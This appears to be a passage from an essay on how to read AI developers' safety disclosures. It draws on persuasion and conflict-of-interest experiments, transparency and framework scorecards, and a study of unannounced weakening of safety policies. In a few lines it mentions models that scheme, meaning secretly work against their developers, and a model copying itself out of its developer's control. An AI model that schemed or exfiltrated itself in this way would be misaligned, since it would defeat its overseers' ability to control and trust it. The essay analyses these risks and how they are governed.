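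Four weeks later, the net change of opinion had fallen to about 12% for the trusted sources and risen to 14% for the distrusted ones, a delayed gain that psychologists call the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggest that people remember the content but stop connecting it with the source that made them doubt it. Someone who discounts a company's claim that "the risk is very low" when it is first published may later remember it as common knowledge.

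The experiment measured only trust. Hovland and Weiss wrote each article in two versions, for and against, from the same facts, so neither source deserved more belief. They also had no neutral source, so they couldn't tell whether Oppenheimer's name had made readers more likely to believe an article or *Pravda*'s had made them less likely to.

### Arguing against oneself

In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether a distrusted speaker could become persuasive by arguing against his own interest. Participants read the views of either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor, who argued that the courts should have either more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for less power, which would have suited him. When he argued for more, he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor.

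Petty, Fleming and colleagues attribute such results to the audience's expectations. A politician who speaks to environmentalists can gain votes by agreeing with them. If the politician disagrees, listeners conclude that the merits of the case must have mattered more to the speaker than the votes, so they find the speaker more trustworthy and the message more valid. This inference is roughly Bayesian, because a self-interested speaker would seldom make a false statement that hurt their own interests.

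It can be hard to tell which of an AI developer's statements damage its own interests. Anthropic's disclosure that it had run contractors' chats for eleven months with its bioweapon filters off was plainly damaging. A warning that a new model is dangerously good at hacking is more ambiguous, since customers and investors can also take it as a sign that the model is powerful. Readers who assume that every alarming statement harms the developer's interests will give developers too much credit.

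Authors can also make smaller concessions by mentioning arguments against their own conclusion, which researchers call a two-sided message. Daniel O'Keefe pooled the results of about a hundred studies in 1999 and found that two-sided messages were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, and seemed more credible to audiences, if they answered the objections they raised. They were slightly less persuasive if they left the objections unanswered. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of advertising found that admitting a drawback made advertisers more credible, but that the benefit depended on factors such as how important the drawback was and whether the advertiser seemed to have mentioned it voluntarily.

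These meta-analyses measure how audiences react to messages, not whether the messages are accurate. Their results give a developer a reason to imitate an impartial author only in part. Raising a weakness and rebutting it helps persuade readers whether or not the rebuttal is sound. Leaving a serious doubt unanswered is sometimes the honest course, but it can reduce the author's support. An unanswered doubt is therefore better evidence of candour than a list of answered objections, provided the doubt is specific enough to embarrass the company.

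### Declaring the interest

An author can instead disclose the interest and leave readers to allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can make matters worse. In their experiment, 147 Carnegie Mellon students played advisors or estimators in a game about the value of jars of coins. The advisors examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. The estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed its value. They earned more the closer they were. Some advisors also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. The other advisors earned more when the guess was too high, and only some of their estimators saw a note disclosing this.

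The game tests trustworthiness as well as trust, because the experimenters knew how much money the jars held, an average of $18.16. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the results in detail.

| Average | Advisor paid for accuracy | Advisor paid for high guesses, hidden | Advisor paid for high guesses, declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
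| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisors exaggerated more when the experimenters declared the conflict. Their suggestions exceeded their own private estimates by $7.10 on average, compared with $3.32 when the conflict was hidden. The estimators' guesses were further from the advice after a declaration, but that change was not statistically significant and was too small to offset the extra exaggeration, so their average error rose by about 30%.

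Cain gives two explanations for the advisors' behaviour. An advisor who expects the listener to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate (strategic exaggeration). An advisor may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned (moral licensing). *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments on both mechanisms.

One flaw in the coin game was that the students tended to guess too low even with honest advice, so exaggerated advice accidentally pushed them towards the truth. That helps to explain why estimators did no worse with a hidden conflict than with an honest advisor. It also explains why the table shows an average guess that was almost exactly right after a declaration, even though individual guesses missed by more.

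A second study, with 261 participants, avoided much of this problem by using four real houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisors suggested an average of about $204,000 when they gained from accuracy, $236,000 when they had a hidden conflict of interest, and $255,000 when they had to write out the conflict by hand below their suggestion. Each pair learned two of the true prices over four rounds together, but advisors who declared a conflict still gave the most inflated advice in every round.

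Readers also find it hard to disregard a number once they have seen it. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. The researchers warned some of them that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer in a particular direction. The students' answers shifted towards the figures, and the warnings made no detectable difference. A developer's estimate that a catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance could similarly shift readers' own estimates, even if they know the developer would like the number to be low.

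Declaring an interest may even increase trust. Cain cites a 2005 study by Mercer in which managers who gave bad news about future earnings seemed more credible, at least in the short term. He suggests that a patient might also trust a doctor more for admitting that a drug company funds her research. People also make exceptions for those they know. Gibbons and colleagues found in 1998 that many people accept that doctors in general can be influenced, but few can imagine it of their own doctor. Regular users of a company's chatbot might make a similar exception for that company.

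An AI developer can't hide that it sells AI, so its readers are always in something like the declared condition. The experiments give them reason to doubt that knowing about the interest is enough to protect them. But the experiments don't show that developers exaggerate as much as students playing a game for a few dollars, since a developer publishes under its own name and faces the consequences.

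Other researchers have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that such experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the person disclosing is lying on purpose. In most professions the bias is more likely to be unintentional. Someone who checks a safety report for deliberate deception may see that the author is sincere and overlook unintentional bias.

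Reputation and competition might restrain advisors where disclosure doesn't. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisors had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisors compete for clients. AI developers also compete, but their customers mainly want a model that works well and have little way of finding out which company better estimated catastrophic risk.

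### Discounting good evidence

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and reject sound evidence because of who paid for it. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) asked 269 internists (doctors who treat adults) to read summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied each trial's rigour, including its size, length and whether it was blinded. They also varied whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or didn't mention funding.

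The doctors' odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a rigorous trial as after a middling one. At every level of rigour, the odds were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the NIH had. The doctors also thought less of the methods in company-funded trials, although the methods were the same. In the Yale experiment, too, knowing the source changed how people read the work.

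Commentators disagree about whether the doctors were right. Kesselheim and colleagues were troubled by the result and argued that a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its rigour, not on who funded it (quoted in Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). The journal's own blog, by contrast, ran a post titled *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (NEJM, 2012).

The doctors have a good argument for considering who funded a trial, even when two summaries describe equally rigorous trials. A summary doesn't show how many other trials the company ran or which outcomes it left out. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a study of general practitioners, cites research in which industry-funded trials more often reached positive conclusions, as well as company documents, made public by lawsuits, that revealed selective reporting. The funder's name is therefore evidence about what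 may be missing. Kesselheim and colleagues couldn't test whether halving the odds was the right correction, because the drugs were invented and had no real effects to compare with the doctors' judgments.

Not all doctors apply such a discount. The study of general practitioners, a randomized trial with three groups, found no evidence that naming the funder or a conflict of interest had a large effect on their confidence in a trial's conclusions. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes in the interpretation* describes a similar experiment with Dutch psychiatrists, whose views of a trial of an invented antipsychotic drug didn't depend on whether the summary disclosed industry funding. This result contrasted strikingly with their stated attitudes towards the drug industry. Psychiatrists who saw company representatives or took company money found the trial more credible, so readers'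 interests may matter as well as authors'.

NEJM reports that the doctors in the American study knew the researchers were interested in the role of funding. This may have prompted them to look for funding information. A reader who opens a system card out of curiosity has no such prompt.

The American results also suggest why developers like to quote outside evaluators. NEJM Clinician notes that of the three funding conditions, NIH funding produced the greatest confidence and was the most likely to change what doctors did. An outside evaluator's name on a safety test could raise confidence in the same way, even if the developer paid for the test and could veto what the evaluator published. Readers would need to know those terms to judge whether the extra trust was justified.

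### Reading silence

All of these experiments concern something the author chose to say. In theory, a fully sceptical reader should treat a missing result as a bad one, which would force developers to publish everything. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people reason this way. In the experiment's game, a sender who knows a number can reveal it or stay silent, but can't lie. The receiver then guesses the number, and the sender gains from a higher guess.

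Senders revealed good numbers and withheld bad ones, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough when a number was withheld. Senders seem to have known this, since their expectations of how receivers would respond were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld.

Hiding a bad number helps a sender only when receivers judge nondisclosure this leniently. As with the coin jars, the researchers knew the true numbers, so they could tell that the receivers' trust was misplaced.

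Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism "in the absence of repeated feedback", which readers of safety documents usually lack too. When a developer leaves a test out of a system card, the public seldom learns the result later, so readers can't learn from experience how suspicious to be. An impartial style might add to the problem. Readers who have just seen a company admit three faults may be less inclined to look for a fourth, though none of these studies tested an impartial style and an omission together. Comparing the document with what other developers report is a more dependable way to notice a gap.

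## Studies that score what developers disclose

Several groups have compared developers' documents by scoring them against a checklist, which makes omissions easier to spot. The scores mostly measure whether a company has published or promised something, which is easier to establish than whether its reasoning is sound.

### Scoring disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions each, with one point for every yes. Of these questions, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 concern its distribution and use. Two team members scored each question independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled disagreements by discussion, then showed each company its scores and considered its reply.

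The average score was 41 points. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle.

The companies disclosed less about their models' risks than about the models' abilities. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of those abilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM supplied the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. Three companies published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, but none gave outsiders the means to check it.

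The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. The averages alone are weak evidence for that, because the team kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged from 2024 and made several others stricter. The sample and the reporting method also changed. All 14 companies filled in their own reports in 2024, but only seven of 13 did in 2025, and the team compiled the other six reports from public material.

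Individual companies provide better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta and Amazon filed reports in both years, but Meta lost 29 points and Amazon lost two. Harder questions alone can't easily explain such a large difference. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) had suggested that the index, along with other pressures, was driving improvement. If so, those pressures weren't enough in 2025, when half of the companies didn't file a report.

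### Scoring promises

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve safety frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored what companies promise to do and deliberately left out system cards and research papers. The study comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk.

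One criterion is whether a company states its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, for every kind of danger it covers. The company might give a number of deaths for biological weapons and a sum of money for cyberattacks, or describe in words a scenario it would not accept. A framework scores 0% if it never mentions risk tolerance, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 25% for partial information, 50% for a decent account with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail, and 90% or 100% for a comprehensive answer. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher proposes each score, two others check it against other companies' scores, and the team publishes the quotations and reasoning behind it.

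Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Overall scores, weighted averages of all 65 criteria, had a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

The standard is deliberately demanding, so a low score partly reflects how young the field is. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best answer any company had given on each criterion. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting commitments their competitors have already made.

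The frameworks were particularly weak on independent oversight. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, scoring 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning something similar. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, in which staff check whether the company follows its own rules. In other dangerous industries, these arrangements help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. A score of 0% means only that the framework doesn't mention the arrangement, so a company may have auditors it hasn't written about. Anthropic's scores are for the May 2025 version of its policy, which it has since replaced.

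### Grading conduct

The Future of Life Institute tries to judge what companies do as well as what they write. For its summer 2026 index, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators by 3 June, including company documents, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts used this evidence to grade the companies on six subjects. Experts graded only the subjects they knew and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

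The table gives the panel's overall and safety framework grades, alongside results from the other two studies. The transparency column covers only the five questions in that index's risk group. A dash means the study didn't score the company.

| Company | Transparency index, risk questions | SaferAI framework score | Panel's framework grade | Panel's overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60% | 34% | B− | C+ |
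| OpenAI | 60% | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 20% | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | – | – | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0% | – | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0% | 16% | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 20% | – | F | F |
| Mistral | 0% | – | F | F |

The panel found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI gave reassuring public messages that didn't match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Many of its examples concern lobbying. Reviewers contrasted the public statements of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, with Google's lack of cooperation on policy. They noted that Elon Musk had personally supported a California safety bill while xAI was silent on most policy questions, and that OpenAI had opposed another California bill that later became law. These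 examples are a good reason to discount executives' speeches, but they don't show that the companies misreported any test.

Mistral, the French company that came last, said the index's framework didn't suit its approach to developing AI models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey and got no response. Mistral's objection is partly right, because a developer can't supervise a model running on someone else's computer, but the company could still publish risk tests and a safety framework. IBM also releases open models, and it earned the highest transparency score of any company.

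### Why the rankings differ

Stelling and colleagues scored Meta one percentage point higher than Google DeepMind, while the panel preferred Google DeepMind. They attribute such differences to their focus on written commitments, whereas other raters also give credit for safety research and system cards. Meta's framework explains more concretely how the company will model threats, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

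That explains the overall grades better than the framework grades. The Future of Life Institute graded frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but the institute's experts still put Google DeepMind slightly ahead. They may have weighed the same evidence differently, or Google's updated framework may have improved its position. The gaps are so small that neither order deserves much weight.

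OpenAI scores higher than Google in both of the other studies but has a lower total on the transparency index. On the index's risk questions, OpenAI scored 60% and Google 20%, but these questions make up only a twentieth of the total. Google earned its lead on other subjects, such as the sources of its training data. A reader interested in safety reasoning will therefore learn more from the risk scores than from the total.

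The order of DeepSeek and xAI also reverses. DeepSeek scores well above xAI on the transparency index because it publishes its model and describes the hardware it trained on. The panel placed xAI slightly higher, partly because xAI has a safety framework and DeepSeek doesn't.

The studies agree that Anthropic and OpenAI have the most detailed frameworks. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent studies, because the scorers read many of the same public documents and the panel used SaferAI's evidence.

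### What a high score can hide

A company can earn full marks for disclosing its reasoning even when that reasoning is weak. The transparency index gives a point for publishing risk thresholds, including thresholds so lax that no model would ever cross them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method, which gives credit for a promise to hire outside auditors without establishing whether the auditors are competent or independent.

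A framework also shows only what a company promised to do. xAI committed in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A scorer who reads only the framework would still give xAI credit for the commitment. The Future of Life Institute also assesses companies' conduct, but it can't verify their claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

Low scores can also mislead, because scorers sometimes miss published information. For the six companies that didn't file their own transparency reports, Wan and colleagues searched by hand and with an AI agent. On 8 to 17 questions per company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed, and on 4 to 16 it missed information they had found. The team combined the two searches. With either one alone, they would have counted some published facts as undisclosed.

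Experts can disagree even when they have the same evidence. On the 2026 panel, two reviewers singled out OpenAI for the breadth of its risk testing, while another praised Anthropic's tests for models that scheme or automate research. When grading governance at companies that disclose almost nothing, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies. Because the individual grades are confidential, readers can't tell how much they differed.

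The published averages are precise enough to make small differences look important. OpenAI scored 2.28, short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. The index lists the grade as a C in its tables but as a C+ in one place in its text. If five experts graded each subject, two of them could have raised OpenAI to a C+ by each giving it a grade one step higher in one subject. OpenAI's drop from a C+ in the previous edition is therefore weak evidence that its conduct got worse.

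Yes-or-no questions produce more consistent scores, as the 89.4% agreement between the transparency scorers suggests, but they leave little room to judge quality. A panel can judge whether a safety argument is convincing, though its grades depend more on who sits on it.

Companies can also tailor their disclosures to the scoring criteria. After seeing their initial scores, the companies in the transparency index clarified or corrected their answers to 19 questions on average and gained almost 10 points, nearly a quarter of the average final score. Some of this is what the scorers want, because facts disclosed to earn points still become public. The problem is more serious with frameworks, because a company can add a promise to its policy without changing what it does.

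Scorers sometimes help the companies they score. SaferAI discloses in its study that it contributed to the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. A company that follows a scorer's advice will probably do well on that scorer's criteria, whether or not it manages risk any better. The Future of Life Institute counts answering its own survey as one of its indicators, so a company's grade partly reflects its willingness to cooperate with the institute.

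### Whether the tests support the conclusions

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, came closer to testing the reasoning itself. They examined how the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro reported tests for chemical and biological dangers. They used STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin had helped write. For most tests, two analysts judged each criterion independently before all three authors settled the result. They then invited the companies' safety teams to object.

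At least one system card fully met eight of the 23 criteria for some test and partly met another eight. No card met the other seven, one of which requires a developer to state what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether the developer would have called the model safe regardless of the test results.

In three cases, missing details affected how readers could interpret a result:

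- **Gemini 2.5 Pro.** Google compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. One comparison flattered the model, because the experts had taken a harder version of that test.
- **o3.** OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers required every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 only 35%. They published that recommended method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it, but it could have warned that its easier version might hide an improvement.
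- **Claude Opus 4.** Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and published no example. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

These findings probably make the industry look better than it is, because the reports were chosen from among the most detailed available. The study covers only three reports and one type of test, and developers have published much longer documents since. It shows that readers lacked the information they needed to check the reports' conclusions, but those conclusions could still have been correct.

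In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argued more broadly that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain why strong test results indicated safety. A related post, *new website analyzing ai companies model evals*, gives o3 as an example. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which put o3 just below OpenAI's High threshold. OpenAI didn't explain how it reached that conclusion from o3's scores on four biology tests, where the model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three.

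OpenAI may still have been right, because a model can answer written questions well without helping a novice much in a laboratory. A developer could test this with a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model improves people's ability to cause harm. The 2026 panel assessed a flagship model from each of nine companies and found that none of the companies had run such a trial on that model.

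Better reporting of tests can't fully justify a claim that a model is safe. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability, and a model could behave worse than anything testers have found. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises a similar objection to an argument that a model was incapable of scheming (secretly working against its developers). The argument was that the model lacked dangerous capabilities altogether, but the tests only showed how it behaved on specific tasks. Even a developer that reports such tests perfectly can only justify a narrower claim, such as that skilled testers tried for a stated time and failed to make the model do something dangerous.

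## How safety policies are changed and how much of the change is announced

A score for a safety framework applies to one version, and developers keep revising their frameworks. Anthropic has issued nine numbered versions of its policy since 2023. Revision makes sense while the science is changing, but it lets a developer lower a standard that its next model would fail. Outsiders can object only if they notice the change, and most will read the company's summary instead of comparing two long documents.

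In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much those summaries leave out. Zhu's silent revision rate is the share of material changes to a framework's commitments that a reader couldn't identify from the developer's account of the revision.

### How the study counts changes

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the frameworks from the twelve developers that published one after the Seoul summit. The collection contains 43 framework texts, along with the developers' changelogs and announcements. Seven developers had issued at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions in the main analysis, which covers 710 commitments.

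A commitment is any statement in which the company undertakes to do something, whether the wording is "must" or only "may". A plain description of practice, such as "we test every model", counts as a firm commitment. Zhu looked for each old commitment in the new version and recorded whether the company had retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. Relocated commitments are those moved to another document or to a list of non-binding recommendations. A commitment that appears only in the new version counts as added, and one that became stricter in some ways and looser in others counts as weakened.

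A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firm the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Material changes include replacing "will" with "may" and dropping an item from a list that begins with "including". Rewording a sentence at the same strength is not material, nor is dropping an item introduced by "for example".

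Zhu then asked what a reader of the developer's account alone would learn about each material change:

- **Announced:** the reader would learn that the commitment changed and in which direction. A general statement is enough if it identifies a specific group of commitments and gives the right direction.
- **Partially announced:** the account names the commitment or its group, but not how it changed.
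- **Silent:** the account doesn't mention even the group.

Microsoft, for example, used to promise to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve months. It announced this change only partially, since its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the discussions may become less frequent.

If *A*, *P* and *S* are the numbers of announced, partially announced and silent changes, the two versions of the rate are:

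- Strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / (*A* + *P* + *S*)
- Lenient rate = *S* / (*A* + *P* + *S*)

OpenAI's 2025 revision had 42 changes, of which 18 were announced, 14 were partially announced and 10 were silent. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and silent changes, is therefore 57% (24/42), and the lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 24% (10/42).

### A small revision in detail

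Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect five weeks after version 3.0. Zhu traced 61 commitments and found that 56 were unchanged in substance, four were weaker and one was new. Anthropic described the revision in a changelog inside the policy, a website entry, and a redline, which is a marked-up copy showing every insertion and deletion. The redline marks all five material changes, so the silent revision rate is zero. Zhu found that without the redline, a reader could fully identify only three of the five changes from the changelog and website entry.

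One of the remaining changes concerns who gives feedback on a draft risk report. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised comprehensive feedback from "separate internal reviewers". In version 3.1, it promises to solicit comprehensive internal feedback but doesn't require the reviewers to be separate. The changelog lists a change in "how we use internal feedback on Risk Reports" but not the removal of "separate", so this change is partially announced.

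The other change concerns which unreleased models a risk report must cover. The test used to be whether a model posed significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models, but the comparison is now with models covered by a previous risk report. Suppose an earlier report covered an internal model more dangerous than any public model, and Anthropic then built a second one just as dangerous. The old wording would require the next report to cover the second model, but the new wording might not. Neither the changelog nor the website mentions this change.

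Without the redline, the strict rate is 2/5, or 40%, and the lenient rate is 1/5, or 20%. Anthropic described the revision on its website as two minor updates and some smaller edits "for style and clarity". It also published the redline, so readers can check that description.

### Results for the larger revisions

Developers gave an account of eight of the twelve main revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 252 (64%) were silent by the strict standard and 118 (30%) by the lenient one. Only the strict standard counts the 134 partially announced changes, about a third of the total, as silent.

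| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 67% | 42% |
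| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Some of the unannounced changes affect central promises. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it couldn't meet the required safety procedures. Version 2.0 replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and Zhu found no mention of this in Anthropic's account of the changes. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. Its revised framework leaves third-party evaluation to the company's discretion, and the twelve items in its changelog don't include this change.

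Google DeepMind had set one of its thresholds at AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, such as twice as fast. It changed this to progress substantially faster than "historical rates", and its announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". The new wording has no number or dates, so outsiders would find it harder to show that a model had crossed the threshold.

Developers announce some large retreats plainly. Meta states in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that the company will handle the risk of AI persuasion outside the framework, although the statement appears under the heading "Sharper capability categories".

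### Redlines, lists and narratives

The most complete account of a policy change is a redline, a copy of the policy with the edits marked. Only Anthropic publishes redlines. It has done so for five of its seven revisions since version 2.0 (itself a revision of the first policy), but not for the largest, from 2.2 to 3.0.

Anthropic explained version 3.0 of its safety policy in a narrative announcement, which it introduced as a discussion of "some of the thinking behind the changes". It explained at length why it had loosened commitments that had applied regardless of what competitors did. It didn't mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved some security-audit commitments to a separate compliance document.

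Itemised changelogs did slightly better than narratives on the strict standard, with rates of 61% and 70%. The difference could easily be chance, because there were only five itemised and three narrative revisions. On the lenient standard the rates were almost equal, at 29% and 32%.

Longer accounts didn't help much either. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words by Zhu's count and left 67% of changes unannounced on the strict standard. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 took 358 words and left 48% unannounced. Zhu argues that the number of separate items matters more than length, because accounts with more items tended to leave a smaller share of changes unannounced. But Microsoft listed six items for 21 changes and OpenAI listed twelve for 42, the same ratio, and their strict rates were 86% and 57%, so the content of each item must matter as well.

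xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so they have no silent revision rate. They contained 88 material changes. Counting them as silent would raise the overall strict rate to about 71%.

Developers also replace policy files without changing the version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, most of them trivial. In March 2025, however, Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a file that had the same version number but no longer covered models that merely match the most capable existing ones.

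### Weaker commitments and vaguer announcements

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The figure stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is left out. This figure excludes 173 new commitments, which have no earlier version to compare. Including them lowers the share to about 48% of all material changes. Developers were loosening old commitments while making new ones, and the study doesn't compare the value of the two.

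On the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were unannounced more often in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes. On the lenient standard, the rates were almost the same, at 33% and 30%. Developers mentioned the subject of a commitment about as often when they weakened it as when they strengthened it, but they made the direction of the change clear less often for weakenings.

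Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger space shuttle disaster describes "structural secrecy", in which specialisation stops anyone from seeing everything the organisation is doing. On this explanation, people writing a changelog record the themes they had in mind and miss individual commitments that changed along the way. This fits the many partial announcements but doesn't explain why weakenings would be less visible.

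The other explanation is decoupling, in which an organisation shows outsiders a formal structure that differs from what it does. Such an organisation would advertise new safeguards and say less about loosened ones, which fits the 70% and 52%. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since changelog writers may simply be proud of what they added. Zhu's counting rules may also contribute to the gap. If a commitment became stricter in one way and looser in another, and the company mentioned only the improvement, the change would count as a weakening without a full announcement.

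### How reliable the figures are

Language models did much of the coding of the changes, with Anthropic's Claude making the first pass and Zhu then reviewing the uncertain and disputed cases. Zhu had also written the coding rules and formed the hypothesis, and no other person coded the changes independently. Because 165 of the 392 changes were Anthropic's, a check by another company's model would have been useful.

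Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed almost perfectly with Zhu about which changes were material, but much less about whether the developer had announced them. Agreement about announcements was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partially announced. The models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, close to Zhu's 58%.

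The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The claim that developers fail to identify most changes clearly is therefore better supported than any exact figure for how many they never mention.

The rates of silent change also depend on how finely policies are divided. If a company rewrites three testing commitments in a section and announces only one, two of the three changes are silent. But if the whole section counts as one unit, and as announced when any change in it was announced, the silent rate is zero. Zhu repeated the analysis with this second method and got silent rates of 49% on the strict standard and 20% on the lenient one. When a section counted as silent if most of its changes were silent, the strict rate was 58%.

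Zhu treats every material change equally, so Microsoft's move to less frequent discussions counts as much as Meta's retreat from "Do not release". A weaker commitment also isn't always a worse policy. In 2024, for example, Anthropic extended a testing interval from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. Zhu has no comparable figures from other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

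### Outsiders who track the edits

Readers don't have to rely on developers' summaries of what changed. METR's *Published company policies* collects the texts by version, and people have long compared them by hand. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that the first policy covered both theft and the danger of a model copying itself out of the company's control, while version 2.0 covered only security.

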